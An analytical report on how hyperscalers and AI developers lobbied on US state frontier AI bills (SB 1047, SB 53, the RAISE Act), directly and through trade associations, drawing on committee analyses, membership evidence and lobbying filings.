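# How Amazon, Microsoft and Other Cloud Giants Lobbied on US State Frontier AI Bills Through Trade Associations

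## The companies, their safety pledges and the three state bills

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale and rent out the computing power. All three also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and have made public promises about testing them for catastrophic risks. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York wrote bills that would have turned promises of roughly that kind into legal duties. Amazon and Microsoft pay dues to several trade associations that opposed the bills. A trade association lobbies and speaks in its own name for the shared interests of the companies that fund it.

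State legislators' decisions matter to these firms partly because of how much money they earn from and invest in cloud computing. Amazon (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud arm, had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company planned $220 billion in capital spending for the year, largely for AI data centres, up from $128 billion in 2025.

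### Three interests in one law

A law on frontier models affects hyperscalers because they develop such models, sell computing power to other developers, and invest in some of those developers.

Amazon trains the Nova family of models, and Microsoft trains models of its own. Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD. A state law binds a developer directly if it is large enough and trains a model above a set amount of computation, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both put at 10^26 operations. The fines are tiny for firms of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If a hyperscaler objects to such a law as a developer, disclosure,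 exposure to lawsuits and launch delays are more likely reasons than the fines.

Amazon's interest as a seller of cloud services is far larger. AWS rents computing power to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that OpenAI and AWS had expanded their $38.0 billion contract by $100.0 billion over eight years. Amazon also announced that OpenAI will use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, under the same partnership. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. AWS also resells both companies' models through its Bedrock service. Cloud providers' marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in 48%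 of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A rule that slows Anthropic's or OpenAI's training runs or releases therefore costs Amazon money too. SB 1047, the earliest of the three state bills, would also have imposed some duties directly on the operators of large computing clusters.

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, by EconoTimes's count from the filings. It had also invested $15.0 billion in OpenAI and committed to buying another $35.0 billion of stock if certain conditions were met. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from operations. Amazon's Anthropic stock is non-voting, so Amazon has a financial stake in Anthropic but no shareholder vote over what Anthropic tells a legislature. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and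 agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Amazon had a financial stake in Anthropic while legislators were considering the bills, having begun buying the company's notes in 2023, but that stake was much smaller than the current figures suggest. Amazon made most of its Anthropic investment in 2026. It also invested in OpenAI in the first quarter of that year, after both states' governors had signed their laws.

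The three interests can also conflict. A heavy rule on Anthropic and OpenAI would hurt Amazon as their supplier and shareholder, but might help it as their competitor. Anthropic's listing papers describe Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors. A light rule that mostly writes existing practice into law might cost a hyperscaler very little and give its business customers some reassurance. What a firm owns and sells is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted from a particular bill, though it does rule out indifference.

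### What the companies had already promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. The commitments, which appear in AGORA's database of AI governance documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), were to test systems internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly what the systems can and cannot do. The administration presented the pledges as a first step towards law, saying in the same announcement that it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

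The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first sixteen signatories. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below those thresholds. AWSInsider (2024) quoted Amazon as "proud to endorse" the commitments. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

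A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. Amazon and Microsoft both published theirs in early 2025. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crosses set thresholds in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or automated AI research until suitable safeguards are in place. Microsoft promised to rate its most capable models from low to critical risk and to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025.

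The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists a February 2026 revision that aligned the framework's scope with regulation. Microsoft now runs the framework's first round of tests on any model that falls under the frontier provisions of the EU's AI Act or of two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### The three bills

California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics to study how the state should proceed.

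SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, aims at transparency. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, and legally protects employees who disclose major risks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the academics' recommendations.

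New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act aims to make large developers write and publish safety protocols for their frontier models and report safety incidents. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, told Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that it largely copied the White House and Seoul promises: "We're holding them to even less than what they promised". The trade associations read the bill very differently. Much of the later argument stems from Bores's claim, because if he was right, companies that had signed the pledges had little reason to resist the bill.

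The SB 53 dates below come from the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the RAISE Act dates come from Andrews and DWT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | California's Senate passes SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 |
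| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature sends the RAISE Act to the governor |
| 13 September 2025 | California's legislature gives SB 53 its final approval |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act after agreeing a rewrite with legislators |
| 6 January 2026 | New York legislators introduce the bill that carries the rewrite |
| 1 January 2027 | Date on which DWT expected the RAISE Act to take effect |

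### How a bill changes in Sacramento

A California bill goes through one or more policy committees, an appropriations committee and a vote of the full house, then repeats the process in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. Legislators amended SB 53 seven times during this process, and each amendment gave anyone who wanted different wording a chance to seek it.

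Outside organisations are most visible in the policy committees. SB 53 went through the Senate committees on Governmental Organization and on Judiciary, then the Assembly committees on Judiciary and on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before a hearing, organisations can register a position on the bill, such as support or opposition, and committee staff list these positions in a published analysis. The public can therefore see at least which organisations took a position, and sometimes what they asked for.

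The appropriations stage is less transparent. Each house's committee formally considers what a bill would cost the state. It moves costly bills to a list called the suspense file, then later decides on all of them in one hearing, without new testimony. A bill it does not release is normally dead for the year. SB 53 was on the Senate's suspense file from 21 April to 23 May 2025 and on the Assembly's from 20 to 29 August. Both committees released it "as amended", so the text changed twice at a stage where the public could see the result but little of the reasoning.

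Legislators can also amend a bill late, on the floor. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September, sent it back to the privacy committee for another vote, and passed it on 12 September by 59 votes to 7. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. No senator had voted against a milder version in May, before Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks in July.

California's governor can sign a bill or veto it, and can strike out spending, but cannot otherwise rewrite it. Anyone who wants the governor to influence the wording has to act before the final vote, when the governor can use the threat of a veto to seek changes. After that vote, they can only lobby for a signature or a veto. Newsom seems to have influenced SB 53 before the final vote, as Wiener thanked him in the signing announcement for "working with us to refine the legislation".

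### How a bill changes in Albany

In New York, the two houses usually work on matching copies of a bill. Each copy goes to committee, and a bill that would cost the state money also goes to Finance in the Senate and Ways and Means in the Assembly. The sponsor can amend the bill, and each amended version gets a new letter. The RAISE Act passed as S6953B and A6453B, so its sponsors had already amended it twice. Both houses must pass the same text, so if one house changes the bill on the floor, the other must make the same change.

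New York differs most from other states in how a bill is handled once it reaches the governor. Andrews explains that the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but this period starts only when the governor asks for the bill. For the RAISE Act, the wait lasted from 12 June to 19 December 2025. During the wait, a governor can negotiate a chapter amendment with the legislature, which is a change that both sides agree to as a condition of signing and that legislators enact afterwards. Hochul's signing memo describes such an agreement. DWT found that the resulting bill would largely bring the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53.

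A company or association that lost the June vote in Albany had six more months to lobby the governor's office over the bill's wording, with no hearing at which to state its position. In Sacramento, companies and associations had to lobby earlier, while committees were still publishing lists of supporters and opponents.

### The question of who wanted what

Even the published lists often name only an association. How can an outsider tell what a company itself wanted when the public opposition came from an association it belongs to?

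According to Andrews's report on the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance Association wrote to New York's legislative leaders that the act would create "layers of busy work" and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The association's members include IBM, Meta and Oracle. IBM and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier. The membership list doesn't show whether they asked for the letter, went along with it, or argued against it in private and lost.

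## How an association forms a position, and which firms belong to which

The associations that opposed the three bills differ in how much say they give the companies that fund them. In some, executives of member companies vote on policy or endorse it, while in at least one the companies provide money but have no vote.

### From dues to a letter

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) lobbies for employers of every kind and has published a fairly full account of how it decides its positions. According to its *2024 Guide to the California Chamber of Commerce* (2024), it has 13,000 member companies, more than two-thirds of which have 100 employees or fewer.

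A CalChamber position starts in a policy committee, which covers a subject such as taxation or privacy. Committees have between 8 and 100 members and meet two to four times a year, or more often if needed. They draft policy and recommend it to the board, a group of 100 senior executives from member companies that meets four times a year and votes on the recommendations. Under the rules in CalChamber's *Committees*, a policy becomes official when the board adopts it and then guides the chamber's staff lobbyists. CalChamber (2025) described the committees in much the same way in the year of SB 53.

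Policy committees take the first step by drafting policy for 13,000 companies, but only "Advocate-level" member companies can put their staff on a committee.

The board probably adopts quite general positions. In 2024 the privacy and cybersecurity committee's stated goal was to promote policies that protect consumers "without stifling innovation" and spare businesses unnecessary liability and compliance costs. The chamber tracks about 3,000 legislative proposals a year, and a board that meets quarterly can't debate most of them individually.

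An association can have little time to form a position. Senator Wiener's SB 1047 was amended on 30 April 2024, and on 8 May the chamber's lobbyist sent senators a detailed letter opposing the new text. Unless a board meeting fell within those eight days, staff must have worked out the response themselves, perhaps after talking to interested members. According to the chamber's guide, committee chairs work closely with staff so that the chamber can "act quickly as issues emerge". A company that cares a great deal about one bill probably has most of its influence in conversations with staff, which leave no public record.

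The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has published the 8 May document. It is a coalition letter, a letter to lawmakers that one association drafts and several sign. Ronak Daylami, the CalChamber lobbyist who was also staff contact for its privacy committee, signed on behalf of ten organisations. They included SIIA, TechNet (a national association of technology executives), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the state's manufacturers, a national association of advertisers and the California Land Title Association. Each organisation listed its own representative beside its name, so each had presumably agreed to the text.

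In one passage of the letter, the signatories objected to SB 1047's duties for anyone who "operates a computing cluster". They took this to mean data centres or cloud companies, and complained that operators would have to collect customers' personal data, predict who intended to deploy a covered model and build in an emergency shutdown. Land title companies had no obvious stake in this. A cloud company, or an association with cloud companies among its members, probably asked for the passage, but the letter doesn't show which. A hyperscaler's concern reaches a senator in this form only after passing through the hyperscaler's association and then through a second association, which wrote the letter.

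TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* says it lobbies for "member-endorsed positions", but does not explain how members endorse a position on a state bill or what happens if a member objects. TechNet sends members a weekly report on priority issues and, for federal legislation, also holds a monthly policy committee meeting. In 2025 it worked on 808 state bills with eight regional directors and one deputy, helped by contract lobbyists in some states. That is about 90 bills for each of the nine, so members are unlikely to have debated every letter.

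In about April 2025, TechNet listed David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer, and Kent Walker, who holds a similar post at Google, on its executive council. It still listed both in about June 2026. A seat on the council is evidence of access and some commitment to the organisation, but it doesn't show whether either man saw or approved a letter on SB 53.

### Associations in which members cannot vote

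Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left tech industry coalition. Adam Kovacevich, formerly a policy chief at Google, launched it in 2021 with money from Amazon, Google, Facebook and others. He told Axios that these companies would not sit on the board or vote on policies, which set the coalition apart from other Washington groups, according to *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021).

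Chamber of Progress repeated the point below its August 2024 press release on SB 1047, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), stating that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". Its March 2024 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee opposing the bill is consistent with that statement, since a staff member, Todd O'Boyle, signed it and it named no partner company (Chamber of Progress, 2024).

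If the rule works as stated, a Chamber of Progress letter does not necessarily reflect Amazon's or Google's view. But a company that can't vote can still stop paying, and a group that depends on its partners' money has reason to avoid positions that would drive many of them away. The rule is therefore evidence that no single partner dictated the letter, but weaker evidence that the partners had no influence on it.

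A single company is also unlikely to be able to veto a position under CalChamber's voting system, since each director is one of a hundred. A member with strong objections would do better to persuade the staff or the committee early. Companies that see a frontier AI bill as a side issue have little reason to obstruct those that care about it, so the position may mostly reflect the views of the latter.

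### Why a company would lobby this way

The most obvious reason to join an association is cost. Few companies could follow 808 bills across 50 states on their own, and TechNet's members share the expense of doing so. TechNet claims that its position prevailed on 87% of those bills, but doesn't explain what counts as prevailing. CalChamber's 2024 guide put members' return on its work in 2023 at $104.7 billion, nearly all of it from bills that it helped to stop or change. This is a promotional figure from an organisation that depends on dues, but it shows what CalChamber thinks its members are buying. When the AI developer Cohere and the chipmaker TSMC joined TechNet in October 2024, Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) explained that growing companies want such groups for support and to fight off bills they dislike.

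Cost is a weaker explanation for Amazon, which can afford as many lobbyists as it likes. But on its own it lacks the standing of a broader group. CalChamber's members employ a quarter of California's private-sector workers, and a legislator who would dismiss a complaint from Amazon may listen to one from local employers.

A fight over another California bill, AB 1018, shows the effect. The bill would have required bias testing of AI systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. *The United States*, part of a series on technology lobbying by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, describes CalChamber as the coordinator of opposition from the technology, insurance, advertising and finance industries. The chamber also ran online advertisements that asked officials to "Keep California leading the AI race". Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a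 nonprofit that supported the bill, told SOMO that about a hundred people were lobbying at the Capitol in the last days of the 2025 session, half of them to defeat AB 1018. The bill's author put off the vote until 2026. Gordon was on the losing side and may have overcounted, but a wide range of industries clearly took part.

A third reason for lobbying through an association is that it distances a firm from an unpopular request. In 2023 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, called TechNet a "political shield" for its members, a phrase it took from Wired. The group also reported in *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) that Amazon had supported nearly 600 outside groups in 2022 and given TechNet at least $10,000.

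Some evidence of this motive comes from 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A lobbyist told Obsolete, for *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, that technology companies all wanted the ban but avoided asking for it directly because they feared the request would look too greedy.

That account comes from one anonymous source, but it is broadly consistent with what the companies and TechNet had written to the Trump administration earlier that year. TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until there were national standards. Amazon, a TechNet member, complained of a "growing patchwork" of state rules but did not explicitly ask for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that displaces state ones. Microsoft's submission didn't mention pre-emption. Yet Obsolete, citing the Financial Times, reported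 that a lobbyist acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the ban.

The theory that firms use associations as a shield doesn't fit all of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta belonged to TechNet but also asked for pre-emption in their own names. A company may use an association to hide or simply to add a second voice, and someone who sees only the association's letter can't tell which.

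A company that lobbies through an association also gives up some control over the message. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to businesses, opposed SB 53 in an August 2025 letter. It argued, among other things, that business customers have in-house experts and are far more able to manage AI risks than individual users are (Business Software Alliance, 2025). This argument suits a company whose main customers are businesses, but it is less useful to a developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users, such as OpenAI, which was also a BSA member.

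### Which company belonged to which association

Connecting a company with an association's letter requires evidence that the company was a member when the association sent it. BSA provides this evidence in a footnote to its SB 53 letter, which lists 40 members, including Microsoft and OpenAI but not Amazon, Google, Meta or Anthropic. The footnote begins "members include", so the list may be incomplete.

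Most of the other evidence is less direct. Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024) lists Amazon, Google and Meta as TechNet members, based on a membership page from January 2022. Obsolete named the same three as members in June 2025, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that Microsoft did not belong. It seems safe to infer from these dates that Amazon, Google and Meta were also members in 2024, when TechNet was fighting SB 1047.

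The joining dates of the two AI developers are more certain. TechNet (2024) announced OpenAI as a new member in a statement dated 24 January 2024, shortly before Wiener introduced SB 1047. TechNet (2024) announced Anthropic on 6 June, according to its news listing. Anthropic therefore joined about a month after TechNet signed the coalition letter against SB 1047, so it could not have had a say in the letter as a member.

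SOMO names Amazon, Google and Meta as members of both CCIA and SIIA. Its article mentions a December 2025 congressional hearing, so it describes the membership after the legislatures had voted on all three bills. The three companies were also CCIA members at the end of 2020. The evidence on Chamber of Progress's funders dates from its launch in 2021, and some of them may have stopped funding it before SB 1047.

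The table shows the years for which there is evidence of membership. A question mark means that the company may have been a member, but this has not been established.

| Association | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Yes: 2022, 2025, 2026 | No: 2025 | Yes: 2022, 2025, 2026 | Yes: 2022, 2025 | Yes: from January 2024, still in 2025 | Yes: from June 2024, still in 2025 |
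| CCIA | Yes: 2020, 2025–26 | ? | Yes: 2020, 2025–26 | Yes: 2020, 2025–26 | ? | ? |
| Chamber of Progress | Funder: 2021 | ? | Funder: 2021 | Funder: 2021 | ? | ? |
| BSA | Not listed: August 2025 | Yes: August 2025 | Not listed: August 2025 | Not listed: August 2025 | Yes: August 2025 | Not listed: August 2025 |
| SIIA | Yes: 2025–26 | ? | Yes: 2025–26 | Yes: 2025–26 | ? | ? |
| NetChoice | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
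| Consumer Technology Association | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CalChamber | ? | ? | Paid it to lobby: 2025 | ? | ? | ? |
| Tech:NYC | Yes: 2025 | Yes: 2025 | Yes: 2025 | Yes: 2025 | ? | ? |

NetChoice, an association of internet companies, signed a coalition letter in August 2024 that urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York and is relevant mainly to the RAISE Act. The Consumer Technology Association represents the consumer electronics industry.

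Tech:NYC is the only association in the table that had both Amazon and Microsoft as members. Amazon also belonged to TechNet, but Microsoft did not. Microsoft belonged to BSA, whose member list does not include Amazon. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a TechNet letter to Microsoft or BSA's opposition to SB 53 to Amazon.

The memberships also overlap, so the associations opposing a bill do not each represent a separate group of companies. CCIA, SIIA and TechNet were three of the ten organisations that signed the May 2024 letter against SB 1047. Amazon, Google and Meta probably each belonged to all three at the time.

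### A member that disagreed and a company that kept quiet

Anthropic's stance on SB 53 is the clearest evidence that a company doesn't necessarily agree with the associations it belongs to. A September 2025 analysis by California State Assembly committee staff listed Anthropic as a supporter of the bill. It listed TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the changes they wanted. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Obsolete had reported in June that Anthropic was a member of TechNet. Unless Anthropic left over the summer, it was paying an association that opposed a bill Anthropic supported.

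The episode also shows that TechNet's "member-endorsed positions" don't require every member to agree in public, because Anthropic did not. Anthropic may have argued against TechNet's position internally and lost, or it may not have argued against it at all. It may also have helped keep TechNet's position on SB 53 at "oppose unless amended", whereas TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright. But SB 53 was a much milder bill, and CalChamber and CCIA softened their stance in the same way, so Anthropic's influence isn't needed to explain the change.

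Anthropic disagreed less completely with TechNet about the proposed ten-year federal moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and objected that the federal government had no plan to replace the state laws. TechNet had asked for a pause on state frontier laws only until national standards existed. Amodei was rejecting a broader measure than TechNet had proposed, although Anthropic had not asked for either.

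Observers could distinguish Anthropic's position from its association's because the company stated it publicly. In a dispute over a privacy bill the same year, Google took no public position, but reporters later found that it had been organising opposition.

The bill, AB 566 by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, requires web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share a user's personal information. Google makes the most widely used browser and earns its money from advertising. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* revealed that in April 2025 Google emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, and asked them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small businesses and lists Google and Amazon as funders. Lowenthal didn't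 know about the emails until a reporter asked about them.

CalChamber and TechNet both registered opposition to AB 566. Google's filings for the year showed almost $100,000 in lobbying payments to CalChamber and $2,500 to TechNet, but nothing to the Connected Commerce Council. A CalChamber spokesperson declined to answer a question about the money. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, asked what the payments were for if not AB 566. CalChamber lobbies on many bills that affect Google, so the payments may have been for other work. The emails, rather than the filings, establish that Google opposed AB 566.

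Google's silence on AB 566 was also normal for the company. It registered to lobby on 17 California bills in 2025 and publicly stated its position on only one, which concerned online age verification. If most large companies behave this way, silence alone is weak evidence that a company is concealing something, and equally weak evidence that it is neutral.

Google's email campaign may have won concessions. Before the final floor vote, Lowenthal delayed the bill's effective date until 2027 and protected browser companies from liability. Asked who had wanted these changes, Lowenthal mentioned only "colleagues and stakeholders". He also had his own reasons to make concessions, since Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024 after Google ran the same kind of campaign. The legislature then passed the new bill, and Newsom signed it in October 2025.

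Recruiting small businesses carries risks that a letter from an association does not. Edward Walker, a sociologist at UCLA who studies how companies mobilise their customers, told The Markup that firms usually try it when they see a threat to their business and doubt that ordinary lobbying will be enough. He warned that it can backfire if the people they approach are not persuaded. That is roughly what happened here. Hopkins thought the email was misleading and talked to reporters, who could then show what Google wanted, which they could not have learned from CalChamber's letter against the bill.

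## What a firm's own filings show: Amazon and Microsoft on SB 1047

Two public records in California help show what a company did about a bill. A committee's analysis of the bill lists registered positions, which show what organisations were willing to say in public but not how hard they lobbied. Each organisation's lobbying filing, a quarterly report to the state, gives the amount it spent on lobbying and the bills it lobbied on, without saying what it asked for.

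Amazon and Microsoft both reported lobbying on SB 1047, so neither company left the bill entirely to its trade associations. Their aims are much harder to establish.

### Reading a list of positions

A committee analysis covers one version of a bill, which staff identify at the top. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, covers the text of 20 March. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, covers the text as amended on 5 June, when more amendments had already been proposed. The Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025), on Wiener's next bill, covers amendments that were only six days old at the hearing, so some of the organisations it lists may still have been reacting to the previous text.

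An association's letter is often more precise than the list. CCIA's *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (2024), about a bill on automated decision tools, opposes the bill "as introduced February 15, 2024". When an analysis gives only the word "oppose", the letter is worth checking because it may identify the version of the bill.

Organisations can lobby without taking a public position, as Google did on AB 566. The electricity company PacifiCorp spent more than $13.4 million on influencing California officials in 2024 and took no public position on any bill, according to *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying* (2025), an analysis by the news organisation CalMatters that LAist republished. However, PacifiCorp was seeking a rate increase, so it may have had little to say about bills.

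The length of the lists can also mislead. Pluribus News reported that a Senate analysis listed more than three times as many opponents of SB 1047 as supporters. That tally counts organisations, so a single coalition letter, like the one CalChamber sent in May 2024, can add ten names. Several of those ten associations had members in common.

CalMatters' Digital Democracy database lists positions on a page for each bill, including *SB 1047* (2024). Using it is usually quicker than opening every analysis, but a reader still has to check which version of the bill each position was about.

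### Reading a lobbying filing

An organisation that employs or hires lobbyists files a quarterly employer report. A lobbying firm files its own quarterly report, which lists each client, what the client paid and the bills the firm worked on for that client. A company that uses outside firms can therefore appear in several reports for the same quarter.

Filing is compulsory, though the penalties are small. The *Lobbying Second Quarter Update* from the state's regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, records a fine of $2,764 for an organisation that filed four employer reports late, or about $690 a report.

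CalMatters (2024) explained that employers report their total lobbying spending for the quarter and do not have to say how much went on each bill. LAist adds that California doesn't require them to disclose which officials' staff their lobbyists met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. The reports normally list a bill only by its number, without the employer's position or any wording its lobbyists proposed.

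A few organisations volunteer their positions on bills. In its reports for 2024, the California Land Title Association sorted its bills under headings such as "Oppose", "Oppose Unless Amended" and "Neutral". It listed SB 1047 under "Oppose" in spring and summer, but moved AB 1008, a privacy bill, from "Oppose" to "Neutral". The entries appear in California Target Book's *AB 1008* (2024), part of a database that gathers lobbying reports by bill. The form therefore allows a company to state its position. Amazon and Microsoft gave only bill numbers and subjects, as most filers do, and a reform of the disclosure rules could require more.

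Listing a bill in a report is not evidence that the filer opposed it. TechEquity, the nonprofit that backed AB 1018 and campaigns for tighter rules on technology, also listed SB 1047, and its entry looks the same as Amazon's.

A bill number also doesn't always refer to the same proposal. In 2023 the organisations reporting on AB 1008 included zoos, solar companies and a distillers' association, and several of them mentioned the western Joshua tree, a protected desert plant. Legislators rewrote the bill in June 2024, and it was about personal data when Amazon's lobbyists listed it that summer. The city of Pismo Beach listed an AB 1008 in early 2025, after a new session had begun and the number probably belonged to another bill. California Target Book warns about this reuse, because the filings don't include the session.

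Filings on SB 53 need the same care. Wiener added the duty to publish a safety framework in July 2025, so a company that reported lobbying on SB 53 for April to June was lobbying on a much milder version of the bill. A company's record on SB 1047 also can't be applied to SB 53, because SB 1047 had different duties and belonged to an earlier session.

The reports also arrive late. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, published the day after Newsom signed SB 53, noted that the reports for July to September were not yet public. Those months include the end of the legislative session, when lobbying is heaviest. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before the third quarter ended, so nobody could have used that quarter's filings to question a company before the veto.

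### Microsoft's reports and its letter

Microsoft listed SB 1047 as one of twelve bills, together with the state budget, in its employer report for April to June 2024 (filing 2927229), according to California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024). California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024) shows that Microsoft listed SB 1047 again, among fifteen bills, for July to September (filing 2974221).

These reports show that Microsoft lobbied on the bill in both quarters, but they don't give a figure for that lobbying. No outside firm reported working for Microsoft on SB 1327 or SB 892, two other bills Microsoft listed, so the company probably relied on its own staff in Sacramento.

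The Markup's August 2024 article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* gives some evidence of what Microsoft thought of SB 1047. It reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers "lengthy letters" about the bill. It quotes Meta, which thought the bill would deter innovation in California, and Google, which thought it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, but it does not quote Microsoft. However, the reporter had probably read Microsoft's letter, and mentioned it in a sentence about technology giants that had been vocal in opposing the bill.

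That suggests Microsoft most likely opposed SB 1047, though it may have rejected the bill outright or wanted particular clauses removed. Anthropic, for example, was offering at the time to support the bill if legislators made several changes, such as dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. Microsoft had at least one obvious reason to object, because the bill imposed duties on operators of computing clusters.

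The Markup also found that the companies had said little, in their letters or elsewhere, about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. The subject was awkward for Microsoft because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. Microsoft may have said little because it had no objection to the protections, or because it saw no advantage in attacking them.

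### Amazon and its five lobbying firms

Amazon's own employer report for October to December 2024 (filing 3011609) lists SB 1047 under both the governor's office and the legislature. Someone who searched only for reports filed by Amazon might stop there and conclude that Amazon lobbied on the bill that autumn.

But Newsom had vetoed the bill before the quarter began, and the legislature had finished its session a month earlier. The wording of Amazon's entry also closely matches that of Ballard Partners, one of its outside firms, which had used an identical list of bills for the previous quarter. Most likely, someone copied an old list. This seems to be common. TechEquity's report for January to March 2025 repeats its list from the previous summer, including SB 1047. Amazon may have had some conversations about the veto or a successor bill, but this filing is weak evidence of them.

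The outside firms' reports for April to September are much better evidence, because SB 1047 was moving through the legislature then. At least five of the firms that listed the bill in July to September were working for Amazon. The figures below come from the California Target Book lists for SB 1327, SB 892 and AB 1008, and include small reimbursements.

| Firm | Paid by Amazon, April–June 2024 | Paid by Amazon, July–September 2024 | Bills it listed for Amazon, July–September |
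|---|---|---|---|
| Ballard Partners | $80,000 (SB 1047 not listed) | $60,000 | 6 |
| Campbell Strategy & Advocacy | $45,000 (SB 1047 not listed) | $60,000 | 10 |
| California Advisors | $61,882 | $60,429 | 19 |
| Pinnacle Advocacy | $34,500 | $34,500 | 6 |
| Boot Advocacy | $0 | $37,500 | 12 |

The payments for July to September total $252,429. Campbell and Pinnacle reported their client as "Amazon.com Services Inc.", while the other three reported "Amazon.com Services LLC", so a search for the second name alone leaves out $94,500.

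The $252,429 Amazon paid the five firms covered work on everything they listed, not just SB 1047. California Advisors listed 19 bills and the implementation of a twentieth, and Ballard's list included alcohol policy. All five firms also listed AB 2930, the bill on automated decision tools, so the total doesn't measure spending on either bill alone.

If each firm had split its fee equally among the bills it named, SB 1047's share would be about $28,000. The true figure could be well above or below that. Nothing in the reports suggests that lobbyists divide their time equally, and a bill that reaches the governor's desk probably takes more work than one that dies in committee.

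The fees seem to have had little to do with SB 1047. Pinnacle received $34,500 in both quarters, although its list of bills changed. Ballard's payment fell by $20,000 in the quarter when it added SB 1047, and it received another $60,000 for October to December, after the session had ended. These payments look like retainers, regular fees that keep a firm available. If so, Amazon might have paid some of these firms about the same amount without the bill.

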